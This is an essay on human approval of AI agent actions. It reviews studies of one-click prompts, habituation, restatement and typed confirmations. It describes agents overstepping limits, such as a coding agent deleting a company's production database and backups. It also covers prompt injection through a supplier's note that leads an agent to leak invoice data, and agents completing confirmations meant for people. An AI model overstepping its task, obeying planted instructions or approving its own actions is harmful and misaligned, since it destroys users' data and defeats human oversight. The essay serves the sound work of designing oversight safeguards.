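# Making people restate an AI agent's proposed action before they approve it

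## Why one-click approval fails and what a restatement would change

An AI agent is a computer program that acts on a user's behalf. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, selects each action, and ordinary software carries it out by running a command, sending an email or changing a file. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses roughly this definition, describing an agent as a language model joined to non-AI components that call and execute outside tools. The tools make agents useful, but they also make errors more harmful, because a user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice but may not read about an agent's bad command until after it has done damage.

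Many commercial agents therefore pause at certain points and show an approval prompt, which asks a person, the approver, to allow or refuse one proposed action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to the documentation page *Permission modes*. Michael and Roesner tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on such prompts at least some of the time. Many people now answer these prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, though the later sample was smaller.

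Designers rely on approval prompts because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, and nobody can list every possible step in advance. The right answer also varies from user to user. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets passport details go only to airlines, which gets in the way of a traveller who books through a specialist service. On this reasoning, the approver knows the task and can judge the step against it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may overreach in trying to help, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file, or pursue a goal of its own. Refusing the action stops it in all four cases, and the approver doesn't have to work out which one applies.

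The person approving an agent's action often has little information about it. Most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 concern prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. In one-click approval, the software requires only the press of a button or key, whether or not the person has read the prompt.

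### The 1,053-tester study

The most direct measurement of how well one-click approval works comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment set up for it. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under test.

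Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, giving a catch rate (the share of wrong or dangerous actions that the approver refuses) of 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, a second model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The remaining 110 commands got past both. One-click approval would therefore have added little as a second line of defence, raising the total blocked from 937 to 943.

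Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is usually called habituation, the fall in attention to something seen repeatedly without consequence. Approval prompts create close to ideal conditions for it, since nearly all of them are harmless and the same keypress clears each one. However, Anthropic did not report how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than habituation.

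In ordinary use, Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts. At that rate, testers refusing at random would have stopped about 32 of the dangerous commands. They actually refused 143, which suggests that some of them were reading. After 50 prompts, they refused only 5% of the dangerous commands, which is so close to the ordinary rate that it gives little evidence of reading. The comparison is rough, because the users and the testers are different people doing different work.

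It is hard to judge how far the 13.6% applies to real projects. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had a decision to defend, since it published the figures to explain why the automatic check would become the default in Claude Code. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that the check still let 11% through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about instructions planted by attackers. Anthropic had reported that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.

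The study's largest gap on restatement is that every tester had a one-click prompt and no group had to restate anything. It measures how badly the button works, but gives no evidence on whether requiring something else of the approver would work better.

Smaller experiments have found people much more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry each approved or denied 18 actions in a simulated day, and blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 20 people given a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. Neither rate is directly comparable to Anthropic's 13.6%. Seven of Yan's 18 actions went beyond the task, and half of the requests in the other experiment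 were unsafe, so participants saw something they should block every few prompts. Anthropic's testers saw only one such action, which is probably closer to a working day with an agent.

Hossain and colleagues also tried better prompts, each on a different group of 20. People refused 56.7% of unsafe requests when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and 67.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The refusal rate reached 75.8% when the interface combined these facts into one statement of the consequence, although the experiment was too small to establish this last increase. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with this fullest interface, compared with 16.3 seconds with the plain prompt, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The interface showed approvers the user's instruction but didn't ask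 them to restate anything. A restatement requirement therefore has to improve on a more informative prompt that still takes one click, either by helping approvers catch something they would otherwise miss or by taking less time or leading them to refuse fewer legitimate requests.

Working developers describe much the same habit in surveys. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. In overlapping answers, 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is likely higher because people tend to flatter themselves on such questions. Among the 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who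 carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to help. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest), and the association held after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Single actions and plans

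In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the task and writes out what it proposes before it edits any source files. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions.

The 39% is not a reliable measure of the scrutiny that single-action prompts have lost, though lost scrutiny may explain part of the gap. A plan arrives before the work has begun and describes it at a level where the user has opinions. But the two dialogs also offer different choices. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who turns a plan down picks "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to change, so a rejection can mean "use the other library" as easily as "this is dangerous". A plan also bundles many decisions, any of which a user might want to alter, whereas a single action such as running the tests is usually fine, so even a perfectly attentive approver would refuse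 very few.

The contrast shows only that people using the same product don't say yes to everything it puts in front of them, so a general unwillingness to disagree with an agent doesn't explain what goes wrong at the approval prompt. The figures come from ordinary use, where nobody had planted a dangerous step in a plan, so they don't show whether the same people would spot one.

### One wrong database, five prompts

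Software teams usually keep a production copy of a system, which customers use, and a staging copy for testing changes. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the staging database, `shop-staging`, but the agent proposes to delete the production database, `shop-prod`.

Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it deleted the production database and its backups with a single request that took nine seconds (Tom's Hardware, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, 2026). The cloud provider, Railway, carried out the request without any confirmation (TechSpot, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, 2026). The incident is evidence that agents make this kind of error,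 but it doesn't tell us how an approver would have answered a prompt.

In the invented case there is a prompt, and the one-click version might look like this:

```
Proposed command:  clouddb delete shop-prod --force
[ Allow ]   [ Refuse ]
```

The only information the approver needs is the word "prod", which is on the screen. It is the critical detail, the part of an action that decides whether the action is right. In other actions, the critical detail might be the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment. But the approver asked for a deletion and sees a deletion, and this may be the sixtieth prompt of the session, so they may overlook the word.

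A restatement requirement is a rule that the approver must type, say or select what the action is before it can go ahead. Applied to the same command, it could take any of these forms:

| Version | What the screen shows | What the approver does |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, by copying | The command, and "Type the name of the database to delete" | Types `shop-prod` |
| Typed, by re-entry | "Which database did you want deleted?", with the command hidden | Types `shop-staging`; the software finds a mismatch and stops |
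| Spoken | The command, and "Say aloud what this will do" | Says "Delete the production database, shop-prod" |
| Selected | The command, and a choice between "deletes the staging copy", "deletes the live database" and "backs up the live database" | Picks "deletes the live database", then allows or refuses |

Copying means reproducing text on the screen. Re-entry means supplying the details from one's own knowledge of what was intended, and selection means picking the correct description or value from several. Speech can be either copying or re-entry, depending on whether the approver reads from the screen or says what they had in mind.

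The versions differ in how much they rely on the approver to notice the error. An approver who copies the name can type `shop-prod` correctly without comparing it with the name in the original request. As with the button, the approver still has to make that comparison, and typing can at most slow them down and keep the name in front of them for longer. With re-entry, software makes the comparison, so the approver doesn't have to suspect an error, only to be right about what they wanted. Selection falls in between, because picking the correct description takes some understanding of the command, but an approver can understand a wrong command and still approve it.

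### Which errors, and at what price

The database case is a slip, an error in carrying out a sound intention, because the agent chose the wrong target. A mistake is an error in the intention or plan. If the user wrongly believes that the company retired `shop-prod` last month and asks for its deletion, the agent's proposal matches the request exactly. The user can copy the name, say it or type it from memory, and the restatement will be correct each time, but the agent will still delete the live database. Selection might catch the error if the words "live database" contradict what the user believed. Restatement can generally expose a difference between what someone meant and what is about to happen, but it is much less likely to help when the two match.

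Restatement can also miss errors made before the agent asks for approval. In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved. An approver could restate the request word for word, or even enter the auditor's name from memory, without noticing a problem, because the raw rows were added to the file several steps earlier. A restatement requirement would help only if it covered the file's contents, and someone would have to think of that beforehand.

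Typing or speaking a restatement adds time to every harmless action as well as to the rare harmful one. Even with buttons, the people in Yan's experiment who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. One of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed already felt that prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Restatement may also produce false refusals, in which the approver refuses or abandons a legitimate action, and it may drive more people towards a bypass, a setting or habit that lets actions run without the approval step. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already start in such a mode. Worse, people might become habituated to restating, just as they do to clicking. Someone who can press a key without thinking can perhaps learn to type a database name without thinking,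 and the restatement would then delay the action without making the person consider it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call for "strategic friction" in agent software, which would make approvers work a little harder. Among other measures, they propose requiring explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential path, and having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The second measure is close to re-entry. They base these proposals on research on other kinds of automation and do not test them on agent approvals. They also concede that users may dislike systems that curb overreliance.

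No published experiment appears to have required people to restate an agent's proposed actions before approving them and counted the errors they caught. It is therefore unclear whether restating an action restores the scrutiny that one-click approval loses, which errors it would help people catch, and what drawbacks it would have. Most of the relevant evidence comes from people who had to restate something else, such as a warning on a computer screen, an order for a hospital patient, a railway signal or an instruction from air traffic control.

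## The steps between reading a request and refusing it

To deliberately refuse a wrong action, an approver has to read the critical detail, compare it with what they intended, recognise that the two differ, and then refuse. A failure at any step lets the action through. If an agent proposes to delete the wrong database, one approver may never look at the name, another may read it without thinking back to the request, a third may think back but confuse the two names, and a fourth may see the problem but press Allow anyway, assuming that the agent must be right.

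The catch rate is the product of four probabilities:

```
catch rate = P(read) × P(compare | read) × P(recognise | compare) × P(act | recognise)
```

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier steps. For example, P(compare | read) is the share of approvers who make the comparison, out of those who read the detail. The formula leaves out people who refuse a wrong action by luck or for an unrelated reason, but there are probably few of them because users rarely refuse prompts of any kind.

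As an invented example, suppose 40% of approvers read the critical detail, half of those compare it with what they wanted, 80% of those recognise the mismatch, and 90% of those refuse. The catch rate is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144, or about 14%. If having to restate the action made everyone read the detail and changed nothing else, the catch rate would rise to 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36%. That is two and a half times as high, but 64% of wrong actions would still go ahead.

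The 36% figure is probably too high, because people who read a prompt without being made to are likely to be more careful than the rest. If the other 60%, who read only because they have to, make the comparison 20% of the time, the share of all readers who compare is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The catch rate is then 0.32 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 23%.

You can't tell from a catch rate alone which step is weak. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which is close to the first total above, but many other combinations of rates for the individual steps would give the same product. Making the testers type the command might have helped a lot if most of them never looked at it, but very little if most looked and didn't think about it.

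### Where people drop out

An experiment on voting comes closer to measuring the steps separately. Some American voters choose candidates on a touch-screen machine, which prints a paper ballot for them to check before they feed it into a scanner. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries and altered the machines so that one race on every printed ballot differed from the voter's choice. The 241 participants thought they were testing how easy a new voting machine was to use. An observer noted who examined the ballot for at least two seconds and who told a poll worker that something was wrong.

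| What voters received | People | Examined the ballot | Reported the error | Reports as a share of those who examined it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 91 | 40% | 7% | 17% |
| A spoken reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% | 17% |
| A spoken question: had they carefully reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% | 33% |
| A written list of candidates to vote for, and the reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% | 38% |
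| The written list, and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates, assuming that everyone who reported an error had examined the ballot. With the reminder, the share of voters who examined the ballot more than doubled, but the share of those voters who reported the error didn't change. As in the invented example, the share of all voters who reported the error therefore rose only in proportion to the share who examined the ballot. The later steps improved most when voters had their intended choices on paper and a poll worker asked whether they had checked each one.

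The groups were small. Besides serving as a memory aid, the written list told people to vote for candidates the researchers had picked at random, which may have made them check more. Eight of the 34 people who received a list didn't follow it, and only one of those eight noticed the error. Counting two seconds of looking at a ballot as reading it is also generous, because each ballot had 13 races and many people who looked may never have reached the altered one. A restatement requirement would direct the approver to one particular detail, so it might work better than a general reminder to look.

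People are good at this comparison when they are required to make it. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues had voters check altered ballots against the list they had voted from, and counted 4 errors in 1,440 contests. The 1,440 includes unaltered contests, so voters may have missed a larger share of the alterations than that figure suggests. They also knew they were looking for changes. Still, the two experiments together suggest that most voters who miss an altered contest do so because they don't make the comparison, rather than because they get it wrong.

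A wrong value is harder to notice when it looks like the right one. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes an earlier online banking experiment in which people received a text message with an authorisation code and the payment details, including the payee's account number. To confirm the payment, they had to copy the code into the bank's website. When half the digits of the account number were wrong, 21% of people failed to notice. When one digit in eight was wrong, 61% of the altered payments went through. The people who missed the changes had copied the code correctly, but they hadn't been asked to copy the account number beside it. A restatement requirement should therefore ask for the critical detail itself, and an approver has a better chance of noticing an error in a name like `shop-prod` than in an eight-digit identifier.

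There is less evidence about the last step, acting on a mismatch. Among the voters who received no extra help in Bernhard and colleagues' experiment, 7.8% identified the error in an exit survey and 6.6% had told a poll worker, so not many voters noticed the error and kept quiet. However, 44 people across all the groups mentioned a discrepancy in the survey, and five of them thought they might have caused it themselves. Someone approving an agent's action could have the same doubt, particularly if they wrote the request hours earlier.

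### Four kinds of wrong action

The comparison can only expose an error if the two things compared are different, and for some wrong actions they are the same.

Restatement has the best chance of catching an error when the agent has chosen the wrong target, because any form of restatement may prompt the approver to compare the proposed target with the one they intended. But the approver must have had a specific target in mind. People often give agents loose instructions, such as "clear out the old test data", and leave the choice of folder or table to the agent. An approver who never knew the folder's name can't supply it from memory, and copying it out gives them nothing to check it against. They have to judge whether the agent made a reasonable choice, which is harder than comparing two names.

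Restating a proposed action may not reveal that the plan itself is bad. Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, forgetting that a colleague paid it last week. The agent proposes the right amount to the right supplier. As with the user who wrongly believed a database was retired, a correct restatement only repeats the mistake. The manager needs more information, such as a line showing that the same supplier received the same amount eight days ago. A restatement could draw attention to that line if it were on the screen, but asking the manager to restate the payee and amount would not add it.

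A harmful effect can also build up over several steps, none of which looks wrong alone. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, while a local violation is evident from the proposed action. In their example of the auditor's file, the approver would have to restate something like "this attachment contains raw invoice rows". Software would first have to work that out by recording which files the agent used to make each new file.

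Hossain and colleagues built such a recorder and tested it without human approvers. It flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when they removed its running record of earlier steps. An approver who restates only the pending action would therefore see little evidence of this kind of error. The full recorder missed the other 11 violations or could not reach a verdict on them, and in those cases the approver would have been restating an incomplete account.

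Finally, the action that runs may not match its description. An approver who restates the description can then complete every step and still approve an action they have never seen.

### Restating the call itself

When an agent proposes an action, the language model generates a tool call, a structured instruction that ordinary software will carry out. It often generates a sentence of explanation as well, but only the call has any effect. The explanation is usually accurate, but it can be wrong if the model makes an error or if planted instructions have steered the model.

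Suppose the explanation reads "Pay Northgate Printing's March invoice, €1,240", but the call sends €1,240 to an account that does not belong to Northgate. If the restatement box sits under the explanation, the approver types "Northgate Printing, 1,240". They have read the explanation carefully, compared it with what they wanted and correctly found no difference. The restatement has only made them more confident. Re-entry fails in the same way unless the software checks the approver's answer against the call instead of the explanation.

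The text people restate should come from the values in the agent's actual call, which software can turn into a readable sentence by fixed rules. A second language model could write a more fluent summary, but that summary might also be wrong. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested 15 language models as approvers, with no human approvers. The models caught 30% of bad actions when shown the agent's own description and 98% when shown a card that software generated from the actual call.

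Even when a request shows the proposed action exactly, the approver may find it hard to judge. A command that runs a script can be hard to judge, and so can an account number, unless the approver knows the number or the software looks up whose account it is.

The approval also has to apply only to the call that the approver saw. Otherwise the recipient could change between approval and execution. European law deals with this problem in payments. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out a rule called "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments that a customer authorises with a code. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, the provider may accept it only for that amount and payee, and any change to either makes it invalid. Providers must also protect the information on the payer's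 screen from tampering throughout the process.

Applied to an agent, the rule would make each approval valid for one call with exactly the values shown. If the recipient changed, the agent would need a new approval. Hossain and colleagues' design follows much the same principle. It shows the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record and checks again if any of them changes after review.

Payments are an easier case than most agent actions because whether a payment is right depends largely on two values, the amount and the payee. A shell command has no standard equivalent of these, so somebody has to decide which values are critical for each tool. The rule is also looser for batches of payments. The code must be specific to the total and the payees, which appears to allow amounts to move between payees if the total stays the same. An approver who restates a summary of an agent's ten-step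 plan would leave a similar gap.

Article 5 doesn't require the payer to type or say anything about the payment. The European Banking Authority has explained that the regulation leaves the technical method open, and making the payer aware of an amount can mean simply displaying it. The text messages in the banking experiment also displayed the payee's account number, and many people still confirmed the altered payments. Linking an approval to an action ensures that the action the approver saw is the one that runs, but not that they compared it with what they wanted. A restatement would have to add that comparison.

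### Four approval screens

The best evidence on how an approval prompt's content affects these steps comes from Hossain and colleagues' comparison of four screens, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. Their fullest screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contains the same facts as the chronological log but highlights the relevant earlier steps and states the consequence.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
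|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Exact details, the user's instruction and a chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

The improvements roughly follow the steps from reading a request to refusing it. Exact details give the approver the right information to read, the user's instruction gives them something to compare it with, and stating the consequence should make a mismatch easier to recognise. This is only an interpretation, because the experiment didn't measure the steps separately and the third screen added the instruction and the log together.

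Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information, and the further gain from organising it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people using the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people using the log, but the 95% credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true difference, runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People using the ledger also decided about five seconds faster. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

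The seemingly small fall in legitimate approvals would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and the rates in the table still hold. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions and add about 58 false refusals. The real rates would probably differ, since approvers who rarely see an unsafe request are likely to approve more requests, both safe and unsafe.

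The ledger shows users their original instruction, quoted word for word, at the top. Under a restatement requirement, the approver would instead restate the agent's action to the software. The experiment therefore supports reminding approvers what they asked for, as the written list did for voters, but it doesn't test whether making them put the action into their own words would add anything.

A designer could quote the user's instruction and ask the approver to restate the proposed action underneath. But sometimes the instruction already contains the critical detail. If the user wrote "delete `shop-staging`", software could compare that name with the one in the call and stop the deletion if they differ, without asking the approver to type anything. Asking a person makes more sense when the instruction is vague and only they know the intended target.

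## Typing the action back

Many programs already require a typed confirmation before they delete something important. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, requires one for deleting a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, the owner starts the deletion in the "Danger Zone" section of the repository's settings. They click once to confirm that they want to delete the repository and again to confirm that they have read and understood the effects. Finally, they type the repository's name and click the delete button. GitHub says the typing is meant to verify that this is the correct repository.

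Such a box compares the typed characters with the name of the repository whose settings page is open, and allows the deletion if they match. It has no record of which repository the owner meant to delete, so if the owner has opened the wrong settings page, it will accept the wrong repository's name and reject the right one. Typing the name only requires copying it, so the owner still has to notice the error.

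A faulty dialog from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows that the software only checks whether the typed text matches a set string. *Route53 resolver bug*, a question on AWS's support forum, describes a box where the instructions were to enter "delete" but only "disassociate" worked. The user got past it with a lucky guess, and someone from AWS confirmed the fault.

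### A word, a name or a sentence

For severe deletions, such as those that could cause an outage, AWS's interface guideline *Delete with additional confirmation* (Cloudscape, 2020) recommends that the user type "confirm", in capitals or lower case, or its translation. The name of the thing to delete appears in bold above the box, along with the consequences, but the user doesn't have to type either. AWS's services don't all follow the guideline. In *Why is there no standards for deleting*, a customer complains of having to type "delete", "Delete", "Delete me", "Confirm" or the resource's own name, depending on the service.

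These variants draw attention to different things. Typing "confirm" may interrupt someone who pressed Delete by accident, but it doesn't involve the target, since the word is the same for `shop-staging` and `shop-prod`.

Typing the target's name deals with that problem but leaves out the operation. In *Suggestion*, a post on the forum of the cloud provider Linode, a customer describes choosing "delete" from a menu instead of "power off" and accepting the prompt without reading it. The customer had selected the right machine, so its name would have been correct for either operation. The customer suggested typing "delete" followed by the name, which covers both the operation and the machine.

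| Text the person types | Depends on the target? | Depends on the operation? |
|---|---|---|
| `confirm` | No | No |
| `delete` | No | Yes |
| `shop-prod` | Yes | No |
| `Yes, do as I say!` | No | No |
| `delete shop-prod` | Yes | Yes |

The fourth entry is a real example of a full sentence that contains no critical detail. APT, the program that installs and removes software on Debian Linux and related systems, used to make users type this phrase before it removed packages the system needed. The YouTube presenter Linus Sebastian encountered it while trying to install the games service Steam on a system called Pop!_OS. It's FOSS recounts that the output listed the desktop among the packages to be removed, but he typed the phrase anyway and could no longer log in graphically. The phrase is longer and sounds more serious than "confirm", but users can type it without naming what they are approving.

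APT's developers changed what the software proposes instead of writing a better sentence for users to type. In November 2021, GamingOnLinux's *APT 2.3.12 package manager updated, will no longer let you break everything* reported that APT would stop proposing to remove essential packages to resolve conflicts. An override still exists, but the error message no longer explains how to use it. Debian's *Do not remove Essential/Protected due to dependencies* gives the developers' reason, which was that such proposals lead to "YouTubers" removing their desktops. If users almost never want an action, stopping the software from proposing it is more reliable than having them type any phrase.

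Even a target's name can be the wrong thing to have people type. HTTPie's *How we lost 54k GitHub stars* describes how the maintainer of this programming tool tried to hide an empty repository, `httpie/.github`, but instead made the main one, `httpie/cli`, private. That permanently erased its 54,000 stars, which GitHub users give to mark their interest. The maintainer had just hidden a similar empty repository on a personal profile, didn't realise that GitHub names these repositories differently for organisations, and went ahead on "auto-pilot".

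GitHub may have required the maintainer to type the repository's name. *About repository visibility changes*, which covers the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, includes that step, but HTTPie's account mentions only a warning box. GitHub's current instructions, *Setting repository visibility*, list only clicks for this change. Typing the name would have been weak protection, because the maintainer was wrong about what the right name looked like. The box looked the same for an empty repository as for one with 54,000 stars, and the maintainer thinks seeing the actual number would have prompted a pause. If a designer wanted people to type something here, the number of stars would distinguish the two repositories better than their names.

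### Pasting and automatic filling

People who can select the name on the screen can paste it into the box in a few seconds without reading it. GitHub's deletion instructions don't mention pasting, but Linux Handbook's *Delete GitHub repository*, an unofficial guide, reports that GitHub blocks it and says the typing gives people time to think. Blocking paste is reasonable for a short name like `shop-prod`. But Amazon's guidelines use an instance called `CMRVMLFVHDVHU0` as their example, and a person retyping 14 meaningless characters would be checking for typos instead of thinking about whether to go ahead.

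Some people have automated the typing. A Firefox extension on Mozilla Add-ons fills in AWS's deletion confirmations for more than 25 services, in any language. Anyone who installs it can again approve a deletion with one click. Fixed words are the easiest to fill in, but software can also copy a target's name from the page.

An AI agent can do the same, which matters if the typing is supposed to show that a person approved. After a coding agent deleted the PocketOS database, the company's founder, Jer Crane, called for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. IP Carrier's *Claude Opus 4.6 Cursor agent goes rogue* (2026) quotes his examples, which include typing the name of the volume (the storage holding the data) and approval by text message or email. The agent never saw a confirmation page because, as the AI Incident Database records, it sent its request straight to Railway's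 interface for other programs.

Adding a field for the volume's name to that interface would not have done much, because the request already contained the volume's identifier, and an agent that can supply the identifier can probably supply the name too. The provider would have to hold the request until the name arrived through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a separate page that only the account owner can open. The separate channel would keep the agent from approving its own action. Typing the name is meant to make the person look at it, which the separate channel alone doesn't guarantee.

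### Installing software from "Miicr0s0ft"

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested whether typing makes people look. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, a dollar each to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which displayed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install Microsoft's Silverlight, a browser plugin the game supposedly needed. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others, with an extra "i" and zeros in place of each "o" in "Microsoft". The 2,277 people who reached the dialog each saw one of 12 designs.

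In the typing design, a person who moved the mouse towards the install option had to retype the publisher's name before they could choose to install. Capitals didn't matter, and the researchers disabled pasting. Cancelling required no typing. The researchers expected people to find this design annoying and included it partly to see how much any design could gain by drawing attention to the name.

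With the plain dialog, 53 of 87 people (61%) installed software from the misspelled publisher. When people had to type the publisher's name, 31 of 96 (32%) installed it. Everyone then answered a multiple-choice question about who the publisher was. Among those who installed the software, 44 of the 53 who saw the plain dialog could not identify the misspelled name, compared with 8 of the 31 who had typed it.

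Typing therefore worked as intended for most people, though those 8 had copied an odd name character by character and failed to recognise it in a list minutes later. The other 23 recognised it but had installed the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who went ahead after spotting the errors often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. The researchers also suspected that some continued because they were curious about an unfamiliar dialog.

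The counts weakly fit the earlier suggestion that people who read only because they have to are less likely to act on what they read. Of the 32 people who could identify the misspelled publisher with the plain dialog, 23 (72%) had refused to install. Of the 59 who could identify it with typing, 36 (61%) had refused. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance.

Some of the benefit may also have come from the matching rule. Someone who misread the name and typed "Microsoft Corporation" would not have matched it, and might have given up, thinking the box was broken. A dialog for `shop-prod` would have the same effect on an approver who had `shop-staging` in mind and typed that. The rejection would be useful, though by accident, because it would show them that the two names differ if they looked again.

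### Counting the harmless cases too

A fall in dangerous installations is not enough to show that people were paying attention, because a dialog that took ten minutes to complete would stop almost all installations, safe or dangerous. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore compared how often people went ahead in the suspicious case and in the harmless one. If typing only puts people off, both rates should fall in the same proportion, but if it makes them examine the name, the rate in the suspicious case should fall further.

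Experiment 2 repeated the test with a different decision. In it, 573 people reached a dialog from a game asking for "upgraded permissions". The harmless version requested a website cookie, a small file that sites use to remember visitors, and the suspicious version requested access to all files and folders on the computer. People in the typing group had to retype the permission.

| Experiment and dialog | Went ahead, suspicious case | Went ahead, harmless case | Suspicious rate ÷ harmless rate |
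|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plain | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) | 0.96 |
| 1, typing | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) | 0.54 |
| 2, plain | 41 of 81 (51%) | 47 of 82 (57%) | 0.88 |
| 2, typing | 2 of 28 (7%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 0.31 |

In Experiment 1, typing barely changed the rate of harmless installations. If typing had reduced suspicious installations by the same small proportion, about 55 of the 96 people would have installed the software, but only 31 did. The difference of 24 people is a fair estimate of how many stopped because of something about the suspicious case rather than the effort of typing. The researchers' significance test, which uses odds instead of percentages, gave p = 0.018, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear in about 2% of experiments if typing had the same effect in both cases.

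In Experiment 2, typing seems to have reduced suspicious grants mostly by deterring people from granting access of any kind. Only 2 of 28 people granted access to all their files, but typing also cut harmless grants by more than half. If it had cut suspicious grants in the same proportion, about 6 of the 28 would have granted access. The evidence that typing made people more discerning is therefore the difference between 6 people and 2, and the same test found no significant effect (p = 0.20).

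Of the 26 people in the typing group who refused access to all their files, 15 couldn't identify afterwards what the dialog had requested. Perhaps they cancelled before reading it, or saw the box and didn't want to type. The suspicious permission was also longer than "website cookie", so the extra typing might explain some of the gap between 7% and 23%.

Typing did better on a narrower measure, which counts only people who approved the action but couldn't identify it afterward. In Experiment 2, the typing group had none, compared with 34 of 81 people in the plain-dialog group, a significant difference (p = 0.014). The measure favors typing, because someone who has just typed a phrase is likely to remember it whether or not they thought about what it meant.

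Typing was the slowest design in both experiments. The chart of delays has almost no numbers, but one value, 42.6 seconds, appears to be the 75th percentile for typing in Experiment 2. If so, about a quarter of the people who granted the harmless permission after typing were delayed at least that long. The figure is very rough because only seven people granted the permission after typing, and it leaves out everyone who gave up.

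### From a security dialog to an agent's prompt

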